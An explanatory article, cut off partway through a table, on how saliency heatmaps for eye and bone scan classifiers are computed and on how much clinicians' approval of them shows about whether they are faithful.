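# Do clinicians find AI heatmaps on eye and bone scans credible, and how much does their approval prove?

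## What a heatmap shows and what a clinician can judge

A medical image classifier takes a scan and returns a score for each of several diagnoses, such as diabetic retinopathy or hip fracture. Most are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and people cannot tell from those numbers why a particular scan received its score. Developers therefore often add a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each part of the image by how much it supposedly influenced the output, usually with warm colours for the most influential parts. Many developers then show the heatmaps to clinicians and report that the clinicians found them sensible. How much that approval proves depends on how the heatmap is produced and what a person can see in it.

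*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) calls heatmaps the most widely used form of explanation in radiology. It also cites a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy studies from January 2016 to January 2021. Of the 490 deep-learning radiology studies in that review, 179 (37%) included some method of explanation, and only one of them formally measured the quality of the explanations. Those counts are old and include other kinds of explanation as well as heatmaps. The review *Current status and future directions of explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that some commercial systems also offer heatmaps, and concludes that medical experts find current explanations hard to understand.

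### The images and the classifier

A retinal fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the macula, which provides sharp central vision. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small vessels, appears as red dots called microaneurysms, larger haemorrhages and yellowish deposits called exudates.

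Optical coherence tomography, or OCT, produces a cross-section of the retina by measuring light reflected from different depths. The retinal layers appear as stacked bands, and leaked fluid appears as dark pockets between or beneath them. A pocket of fluid can fill much of an OCT image, while a microaneurysm covers a few pixels. A bone radiograph is an ordinary X-ray image, which shows everything between the X-ray tube and the detector on one flat picture. A fracture may appear as a thin dark line or a step in the bone's outline, or it may hardly show at all. Radiographs also often contain side markers, plaster or metal, which the network can use in addition to the bone.

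The classifier receives each of these images as a grid of numbers. It is typically a convolutional network, which passes the grid through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood of the layer below, then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard formula. The result is a stack of smaller grids called feature maps, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. The final layers combine the feature maps into one score per diagnosis.

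Developers train the network on many labelled scans, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The label usually applies to the whole scan and does not mark the lesion, so training does not require the network to use the lesion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background, which works well for cars on highways but not for cars photographed elsewhere. Such a cue is called a shortcut. In a medical scan, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease.

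### How the colours come about

An attribution method computes a heatmap from a trained network and an image. There are several, and they measure different things. In the formulas below, S is the score for the diagnosis in question and x is the image.

The plain gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed for every pixel how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly:

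heat at pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels, and for a colour image the method keeps the largest of the three channel values. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", and adds that the raw maps tend to be noisy. That phrase is loose, because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. A patch of healthy retina can have a large gradient because darkening it would make it look more like a haemorrhage.

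Conversely, the gradient can be zero for an input that determines the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, x, and score S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the score is 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′ (usually all black) and moves in a straight line to the real image, adding up the gradients on the way:

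heat at pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score. For an image, the pixel attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well enough.

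The choice of baseline matters because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Against a black baseline, a black pixel gets exactly zero, however the network uses it. This can be a problem for dark findings, such as a fracture line. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented the method, also tried it on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. In the one fundus photograph they present, the heatmap highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the rim and negative values inside. They concluded that the network concentrates on lesion boundaries. They marked the visible lesions themselves and confirmed the match by eye.

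Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient signal passes through a ReLU wherever the unit was active. Springenberg and colleagues added a second condition:

pass the signal back only if the unit was active and the signal is itself positive; otherwise send zero

The method produces much cleaner pictures, but it discards every signal that would have lowered the activation under study, and its inventors note that the result is no longer a true gradient. Such sharp detail can come from the image as much as from the network. Researchers check for this by randomising the network's weights.

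Relevance propagation treats the score as a quantity to share out. In the version of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the output unit starts with relevance R equal to the score. Each unit k then hands its relevance down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

share of unit i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

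Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of the connection. If a unit with relevance 2 received +3 from one input and −1 from another, it passes +3 and −1 back to them, and the total stays at 2. Bach and colleagues define the approach by such conservation constraints, which a family of rules can satisfy.

Deep Taylor decomposition belongs to this family. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive the sharing rule for each unit from a Taylor expansion, a linear approximation taken around a point where that unit's relevance would be zero. For layers with positive inputs, this leads to a rule that divides relevance among the positive contributions only. In the example just given, the first input gets all 2 and the second gets nothing. The map has no negative values, so it cannot show evidence against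 the diagnosis. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that adding up correctly and having no negative values are not enough, because a map that spreads the score evenly over every pixel meets both conditions, as does one that gives the whole score to the first pixel.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ, average those gradients over each map to get one weight αₖ per map, add up the weighted maps, and apply a ReLU:

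αₖ = average over cells of ∂S / ∂Aᵏ

heat = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In an invented network with two feature maps of 2×2 cells, the gradients average 0.5 for the first map and −0.25 for the second. The top left cell of the heatmap is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2, and the top right is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The bottom cells are −0.25 and −0.5, which the ReLU changes to zero.

| Cell | Map 1 | Gradient 1 | Map 2 | Gradient 2 | Grad-CAM | Without averaging |
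|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows HiResCAM, a variant that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) included in a comparison of heatmap methods. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of by the average, which moves the brightest cell from top left to top right even though the network, image and score are the same. If a fracture ran through the top left of the image, a surgeon would be pleased with the original heatmap and puzzled by the HiResCAM one.

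Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used gave a 14×14 grid, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide on an input 224 pixels wide. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the scan, which creates the smooth edges of the coloured blobs.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey patch and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. The heat at a position is the drop in the score:

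heat at position r = S(x) − S(x with a grey patch at r)

Covering parts of the scan with grey squares comes closest to an experiment on the network, but the results can mislead. Training images rarely contain grey squares, so the score may fall just because the picture looks strange. And if either of two haemorrhages is enough for the diagnosis, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so the heatmap highlights neither.

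Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference for judging other methods on 2,510 everyday photographs. The rank correlation with the occlusion map was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means full agreement. They reasonably took this as evidence that Grad-CAM was the more accurate of the two, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

### Four ways for a heatmap to be good

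People who call a heatmap "good" may have any of four properties in mind.

| Property | Definition | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | How well the heatmap fits what an expert expects a sound diagnosis to rest on | An expert's opinion |
| Faithfulness | How well the heatmap reflects what actually changes the model's output | Experiments on the model |
| Localisation accuracy | How closely the heatmap overlaps an expert's outline of the lesion or fracture | Outlines and a measure of overlap |
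| Usefulness | Whether seeing the heatmap makes clinicians' own decisions better | Clinicians deciding with and without it |

The argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that many researchers conflated the two, often without naming either. They credit the distinction partly to Herman (2017), who in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* contrasted "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as possible, with "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that accuracy to better fit what users expect and prefer. The Grad-CAM paper had made a similar distinction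 between faithfulness and interpretability a year before Herman.

Herman also warned that if researchers rate explanation methods by asking people to judge them, the methods that match people's expectations will score well, and other researchers will copy them.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction is correct. In experiments using *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

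Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so anyone looking for a case where the two differ will nearly always find one. They think it is more practical to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

Localisation accuracy is more objective than an opinion, but it still measures how well the heatmap matches an expert's judgement, not how well it reflects what the network used. One common version, the pointing game, checks whether the hottest point falls inside the expert's outline of the lesion. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on this test and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35. A low score could mean that the heatmap doesn't reflect what the network used, or that the network did rely on something outside the lesion, which need not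 be a fault if the surrounding tissue is informative.

Highlights can be useful even if they have nothing to do with how a model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve.

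### One scan, two heatmaps

A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, as an invented case shows. A fundus photograph from a diabetic patient shows a cluster of haemorrhages below the macula. The camera at the referral hospital leaves a small notch in the black border of every picture. Because that hospital sees the advanced cases, the notch predicts disease in the training data, and the network has come to depend on it. The network gives this photograph a score of 0.93. Covering the haemorrhages with a grey patch lowers the score only to 0.92, while covering the notch lowers it to 0.20.

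Suppose two attribution methods each produce a heatmap for this photograph. The first method responds strongly to local contrast, and its map colours the haemorrhages. An ophthalmologist would approve of this map because it marks the disease, even though the haemorrhages had almost no effect on the score. The second map colours the notch. The ophthalmologist would probably dismiss it as a malfunction, but it is the accurate map, and the hospital could have learned from it that the network may fail on pictures from another camera.

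Durak and colleagues describe both kinds of mismatch and worry more about the plausible but unfaithful map, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. They also warn that when two methods disagree, a clinician who picks the map that matches clinical intuition introduces confirmation bias into what was supposed to be a check.

A milder version of the invented case occurs in real data. Poolpol and colleagues compared heatmap methods on a breast MRI classifier. In the malignant case they illustrate, every method that targets a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion. They then removed regions from the 116 test scans, hottest first, and tracked the model's average confidence. A lower average means the highlighted regions mattered more to the model. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a method called GMAR about 0.45, compared with 0.512 when regions were removed in random order. So methods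 whose maps all looked right on the tumour differed considerably in how much of the model's behaviour they captured. This comparison should not be given too much weight, because the classifier was only 57% accurate and one illustrated case is being set against averages over all the scans.

### What the clinician sees

A clinician can see where the colour lies on a heatmap and can judge what it covers better than a computer scientist could. An ophthalmologist can tell whether the hot region contains a haemorrhage or a normal vessel, whether the map has missed a second lesion, and whether there is colour where the image contains no anatomy. An orthopaedic surgeon can likewise tell whether the colour is on a fracture line or a side marker.

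A heatmap does not show what the network computed at the place it highlights. Colour over the neck of the femur could reflect a response to the fracture line, thin bone, the angle of the leg or the exposure of the film. The clinician also cannot see whether the score would fall if the region were different, or how much negative evidence a ReLU removed before the heatmap was displayed. Many displays stretch the colours so that the hottest point is always red, so red may represent a large influence or a tiny one.

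Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. This seems right as a rule for measurement. But once experiments have established that a map is reasonably faithful, experts still have to judge whether the highlighted structure is a sign of disease.

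An odd-looking map is also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could find no empirical test that distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. Colour on a side marker, for example, may mean that the network uses the marker or that the method tends to highlight sharp white edges.

Inspecting a heatmap can still start a useful inquiry. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Location alone could not show which features of the faces mattered, so they checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept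 the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, which supports their suspicion that the network had relied on gender, though the new photographs may have helped in other ways.

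## Three ophthalmologists describe heatmaps without knowing what was predicted

When Selvaraju and colleagues inspected their heatmaps, they knew that the network was sorting doctors from nurses, so they had some idea what to look for. A team at Google arranged a review of retinal heatmaps in which the reviewers did not know what the network was predicting. The team, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, investigated whether a fundus photograph contains information about a person's risk of heart disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* appeared as a preprint in 2017, and a journal version followed in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018.

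### The predictions and the review

The team trained its networks on 1,779,020 photographs from 284,335 patients. Most came from EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers aged 40 to 69. The test photographs came from 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients.

The networks estimated the age of the UK Biobank participants with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age every time. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that a network scoring one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman would rank them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smoking was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.71.

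Poplin and colleagues generated 100 heatmaps for each prediction and shuffled all 800 together. Three ophthalmologists ticked the features that each map highlighted, without knowing which prediction it was meant to explain. The table lists their answers alongside the main networks' results. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over recent months.

| Prediction | Main network | Guessing | Vessels | Optic disc | Non-specific |
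|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | error 3.26 years | 7.06 | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoker | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| HbA1c | error 1.39 points | 1.67 | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | error 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | error 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | error 3.29 | 3.62 | 1% | 6% | 99% |

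The last three columns give the share of maps in which the doctors "agreed" that the feature was highlighted. The preprint does not say whether that meant two doctors or all three, or how often they differed. One map could count in several columns. "Non-specific" covers maps with even colour across the whole image or colour along its circular border. The seven predictions account for 700 of the 800 maps, and the preprint does not explain the other 100.

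The journal version seems to have kept the figures for sex, since *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the same 78% and 71%. It also added that the ophthalmologists "repeatedly reported highlighting of the macula for the gender predictions", as quoted in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). The preprint's table has no column for the macula, and its text does not mention this highlighting.

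### What the blinding achieved

An ophthalmologist who knows that a heatmap concerns blood pressure will expect it to highlight vessels, because high blood pressure damages them. Vessels also run across most of the retina, so a patchy map will nearly always colour some of them, and a willing reviewer could tick "vessels" every time. Poplin's reviewers did not know which maps concerned blood pressure. They ticked "vessels" for 98% of the systolic blood pressure maps but only 1% of the body mass index maps, so they were not ticking it out of habit. Shuffling the maps probably helped too, since someone who sees a hundred similar maps in a row may settle on an answer early.

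The reviewers found nearly all the diastolic maps non-specific, which is puzzling because one would expect the same vessels to matter for both systolic and diastolic pressure. The two tend to rise and fall together, and the main network predicted them about equally well, accounting for 36% and 32% of the variation between patients, respectively. Poplin and colleagues suggest that the signal for such predictions may be spread more diffusely through the image. Another possibility is that the heatmap method failed for diastolic pressure. Reviewers who knew the expected answer might have found vessels in the diastolic maps too, which would have hidden the discrepancy.

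A heatmap can also look sensible when the prediction is poor. The main network accounted for only 9% of the variation in HbA1c, but the reviewers ticked vessels for 78% of the HbA1c maps. They may have ticked "vessels" loosely, since according to the preprint's text these maps tended to highlight the area around the vessels.

Ophthalmologists cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's by looking, so the three reviewers, blinded or not, had no expectation about where a network should find the difference. If the sex maps had highlighted the lower edge of the retina, no reviewer could have called them wrong, so the reviewers' descriptions could not validate these maps.

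The preprint says that the models for sex "primarily highlighted the optic disc", but the reviewers ticked vessels almost as often (71% against 78% for the disc), and with 100 maps that gap could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that they ticked the disc far more often for sex than for any other prediction, where the figure never exceeded 33%.

### Heatmaps from a different network

Poplin and colleagues trained separate, smaller networks to produce the heatmaps, one for each prediction, using a technique called soft attention. Their main results came from averaging ten large networks, each with 22 million adjustable numbers and trained to make several predictions at once. They describe the smaller networks as less powerful and do not report their accuracy.

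With soft attention, unlike Grad-CAM, the network produces the map as part of its own calculation. In the standard form, it first turns the image into a grid of regions, each with a list of features aᵢ. An extra layer gives every region a number eᵢ, and the network converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The prediction then depends on the weighted average of the features, Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ, and the heatmap displays the weights αᵢ.

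The weights have the advantage of being a real part of the computation, but they do not measure influence on the output. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.7 and features worth 0.1 to the final score, while another has a weight of 0.2 and features worth 2. The first contributes 0.07 and the second 0.4, even though the first is much hotter on the map.

Because the weights must add up to 1, the network produces a map even when no region is very useful. It can then spread the weights evenly or put them somewhere harmless, such as the border. The preprint gives both patterns as examples of non-specific maps, so the diastolic and body mass index maps may mean only that the small networks had learned little.

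Even a perfect account of a small network would not explain how the large ones work, because a larger network may pick up fine textures that a smaller one misses. The preprint reports no test of whether the two relied on the same regions. Poplin and colleagues nevertheless argue that the maps, together with consistent results in two data sets, suggest that the predictions will generalise and reflect real disease processes. But of the seven predictions in the table, only age and sex had results in both data sets. Systolic blood pressure, where the vessel maps are most reassuring, had results in one.

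In Google's announcement, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Peng (2018) went further, writing that the team had opened the "black box" and that explaining how the algorithm makes its prediction gives doctors more confidence in it. The announcement does not mention the smaller networks that produced the heatmaps. A doctor who came to trust the large networks because of these heatmaps would be relying on evidence from the smaller ones.

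### How networks tell sex from the retina

Other researchers have since tested the optic disc more directly. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and reached 82.9% accuracy for sex. They then made occlusion maps for 120 photographs. Covering the area around the disc strongly affected the prediction in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. Occlusion has the weaknesses already described, but they did at least test the same classifier whose accuracy they reported.

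A different kind of network, the BagNet, produced a similar result. It scores small patches of the image separately and combines the scores, so a map of them shows how much each patch contributed to the prediction. Delavari and colleagues describe a study in which a BagNet predicted sex, with the disc supplying evidence mostly for "male" and the macula mostly for "female". *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* cites another classifier, by Munk and colleagues, for which features of the disc were important.

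The evidence for the macula is less direct. Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It was right for 85.4% of eyes without disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula, and for 69.4% of those with foveal disease. They inferred that the network relies on the fovea. The lower accuracy may also reflect other abnormalities, which are common in eyes with foveal disease, or the network's training on mostly healthy volunteers.

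Korot and colleagues also tested the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that they had set aside because specialists could not see the disc, vessels and macula well enough to grade them. The network still identified sex correctly in 77.0% of these. Much of the information it used was therefore still present in photographs where a specialist would struggle to make out the anatomy, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining its success by the structures doctors can name.

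The ophthalmologists had ticked roughly the right place, though not the only one. Finding out what differs there between men and women has been harder. Dieck and colleagues drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' positions and sizes, and the distance between them, overlapped heavily between the sexes. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angle between vessels leaving the disc was related to sex. People who were taught this rule in an online quiz scored 54% on average, barely better than guessing. Either the angle explains little of the network's success or people are bad at judging it.

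Measurements of known features do better than that. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which the same group reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults by combining vessel angles, disc shape and position, and colour around the disc. Women had more oval discs, and one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one data set without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

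They guarded against this in their own study. They trained networks on photographs of healthy eyes and made heatmaps by multiplying Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation. They also used a network to alter photographs so that its prediction shifted towards male or female. The pictures suggested that men have more prominent vessels, a more prominent optic disc and a darker ring of tissue around the disc. The researchers turned these ideas into 14 measurements, tested them on 100 new photographs, and then tested nine of them on another 400.

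In the first 100 photographs, men's discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations. In the next 400, the difference shrank to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. The disc's brightness and the sharpness of its edge did not differ significantly even in the first set. The 400 photographs again showed the darker ring and, on several measures, a richer vessel network, but each difference was small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. When a reviewer ticks "optic disc", the useful information may therefore lie in the vessels that leave the disc or in the tissue around it, and the tick doesn't show which.

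Delavari and colleagues conclude that the network uses the differences they confirmed, because its heatmaps and altered pictures had suggested them. This does not quite follow, because their measurements show that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, but they did not change the ring or the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's score changed. They also made their heatmaps with a simpler, somewhat weaker network because its pictures were easier to understand, much as Google had used smaller networks for its maps.

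The confirmed features carry information that people can learn to see. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had judged patients' sex no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards.

What the heatmaps highlight also depends on the patients. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) found that in photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, the maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and main vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the same group had found that the maps highlighted the same structures in both sexes. They hypothesize that diabetic women may be more prone to macular swelling, and diabetic men to the growth of abnormal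 new vessels. They did not follow this up with measurements on fresh photographs, the step at which the difference in disc size had disappeared.

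## Panels of eye specialists score competing heatmap methods

The ophthalmologists in the Google study described where the colour lay on each heatmap but were not asked how good the heatmap was. Two later studies asked eye specialists to score heatmaps that several attribution methods had produced from the same OCT scans. Specialists who compare maps can at least prefer one to another, which a reviewer who sees only one map cannot do.

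### Thirteen methods on sixty scans

Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, trained a standard convolutional network on 84,000 OCT scans to tell healthy retinas from those with choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal vessels that grow beneath the retina and leak), diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the macula in people with diabetes) or drusen (small deposits that push the retina's pigment layer up into bumps). The network diagnosed 99.3% of 1,000 further scans correctly.

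The team then applied 13 common attribution methods to 60 scans, 20 for each disease, producing 780 heatmaps. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists, with a median of five years' experience in retinal diagnosis, scored every heatmap from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant), giving nearly 11,000 scores.

Deep Taylor decomposition came first, with a median rating of 3.85. Guided Backpropagation was second, some way behind, and SHAP was a close third. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the network's score among the pixels. Integrated Gradients, a common choice for retinal heatmaps, had a median of 2.5. Occlusion did worse than the methods that work from the network's internal signals.

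The clinicians explained that Deep Taylor covered more of the diseased area. They noticed that nearly all the methods coloured mainly the boundaries of lesions. SHAP also coloured the inside of the swelling, but the clinicians marked it down for covering only part of the swelling. Some clinicians found the blue speckle on certain maps distracting.

The blue marked evidence against the diagnosis, which Deep Taylor maps cannot show. Singh and colleagues note that a working system could remove the blue, but they kept it to compare the methods' original outputs. Some of Deep Taylor's lead may therefore come from how the maps were displayed. They report no comparison with the blue removed.

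Guided Backpropagation's second place is more troubling, because Singh and colleagues warn that the method acts as an edge detector and does not reveal how the model reaches its decisions. On an OCT scan, disease bends and breaks the boundaries between the retinal layers, so a map of the edges will often colour the right places. If the warning is correct, 14 clinicians preferred an edge detector to most of the methods meant to explain the network. Deep Taylor is also suspect, because both methods' maps can stay nearly the same when researchers randomise the network.

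### Why 3.85 is not a mark out of five

Singh and colleagues subtracted each clinician's own average from that clinician's scores and then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5. The median of 3.85 they reported therefore comes from adjusted scores, and it may not indicate solid approval.

Two invented raters show the effect. A generous one finds all three maps fairly relevant, while a harsh one gives even the best map only 2 out of 5.

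| | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater, original scores | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harsh rater, original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous rater, minus own average of 4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harsh rater, minus own average of 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Either rater, rescaled to 0–5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

After the adjustment, the two raters' scores are indistinguishable. The harsh rater's 2 has become a 5, and the generous rater's respectable 3 has become a 0. The article does not give the exact rescaling formula, but this example comes out the same whether the team rescaled each rater's scores separately or all of them together. If the team rescaled them separately, a rater who saw hardly any difference between the maps would also end up with scores spanning the whole scale.

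The subtraction is useful because some people give high marks and others low ones whatever they are rating, and it removes that difference. Psychologists do the same with questionnaires, where they call it ipsatisation. *On being better than average in values* explains that an adjusted score no longer has an absolute meaning and is instead relative to the person's other answers. *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies* likewise describes the result as a relative score.

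Deep Taylor's score of 3.85 means that the clinicians tended to place it near the top of the 13 methods, not that they found its maps 77% relevant. A panel that disliked all 13 could have produced the same score. Integrated Gradients' 2.5 likewise only places it in the middle of the group. The team offers the original scores on request, and these would show how relevant the clinicians found the best maps.

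A median score can also hide inconsistent performance. Scores for Simonyan and colleagues' plain gradient map clustered around 3.25 and 1.75 because the map covered much of the lesion on some scans and missed it on others. Singh and colleagues therefore considered the map less suitable than Integrated Gradients, even though the map's median was higher.

### How far the clinicians agreed

To find out whether the clinicians liked the same maps, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the same items. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, and there are n items, then

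ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two raters' orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose one rater ranks five maps 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same maps 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank are 4, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5.

Most pairs of clinicians had correlations of around 0.5, which Singh and colleagues call moderate, and the highest was 0.76. One optometrist's scores correlated slightly negatively with those of two ophthalmologists, perhaps because the optometrist had less experience with OCT. Raters can agree much more closely when what they judge is plainly visible. In *The Kesty Hyperpigmentation Scale*, a study of a scale for dark patches on the face, correlations for 11 pairs of raters ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

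A correlation only compares orderings, so the generous and the harsh rater above have a perfect correlation of 1, although they never gave a map the same score. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using correlation to measure agreement. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that whether this matters depends on the purpose. Raters who order items similarly can pick the best of several, but to decide whether an item passes a fixed standard, they must also mean the same thing by the same score. The 2021 panel could therefore help a developer choose between methods, but its agreement figures cannot support a claim that the chosen maps are good enough for a clinic.

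### High accuracy and a wish for explanations

The article contains two other encouraging numbers. The first is the network's accuracy of 99.3% on scans from the same collection as the training data. The network could have achieved this without relying on the lesions, since a shortcut that appears throughout a collection works just as well on the test scans.

The network's accuracy also limited what the panel could learn. With an error rate of 0.7%, the network would be expected to misdiagnose fewer than one in 60 scans, so the clinicians had almost no chance to see whether heatmaps look different when it is wrong, which is when a doctor would most need them to. The clinicians also scored no healthy scans, so the study doesn't show what the methods highlight when there is no lesion.

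Afterwards, 11 of the 14 clinicians (79%) said they would prefer to have an explainable system assisting them in practice. One ophthalmologist called the system "a definite boon to the armamentarium". Singh and colleagues take this as a high degree of acceptance, and it is reasonable evidence of demand. But clinicians can want explanations even if these particular ones are wrong, and the study did not measure whether the maps improved diagnoses. The article also says that "most" of the clinicians had no part in the design process, which implies that some did.

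### Twelve candidates and a screening

The second study avoided some of these problems. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, trained a transformer to sort OCT scans into six classes: the four from the 2021 study plus central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the retina) and macular hole. A transformer cuts the scan into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates every token using information from the others. Weights called attention determine how much each token contributes to the update of another.

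The network learned from 18,000 public scans and 334 from a Greek hospital, and reached 97% accuracy in cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set. On 306 scans from a different Greek eye institute, it was right 91.8% of the time but recognised only 78% of central serous chorioretinopathy cases.

The team started with 12 kinds of heatmap. An ophthalmologist and an AI specialist each scored 100 maps of every kind from 0 to 4. They took marks off for colour outside the retinal layers, colour on the background, and diffuse patterns with no clear anatomical location.

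| Heatmap | What it is based on | Ophthalmologist | AI specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAST, version 1 | How much each patch differs from the whole image | 3.38 | 3.25 |
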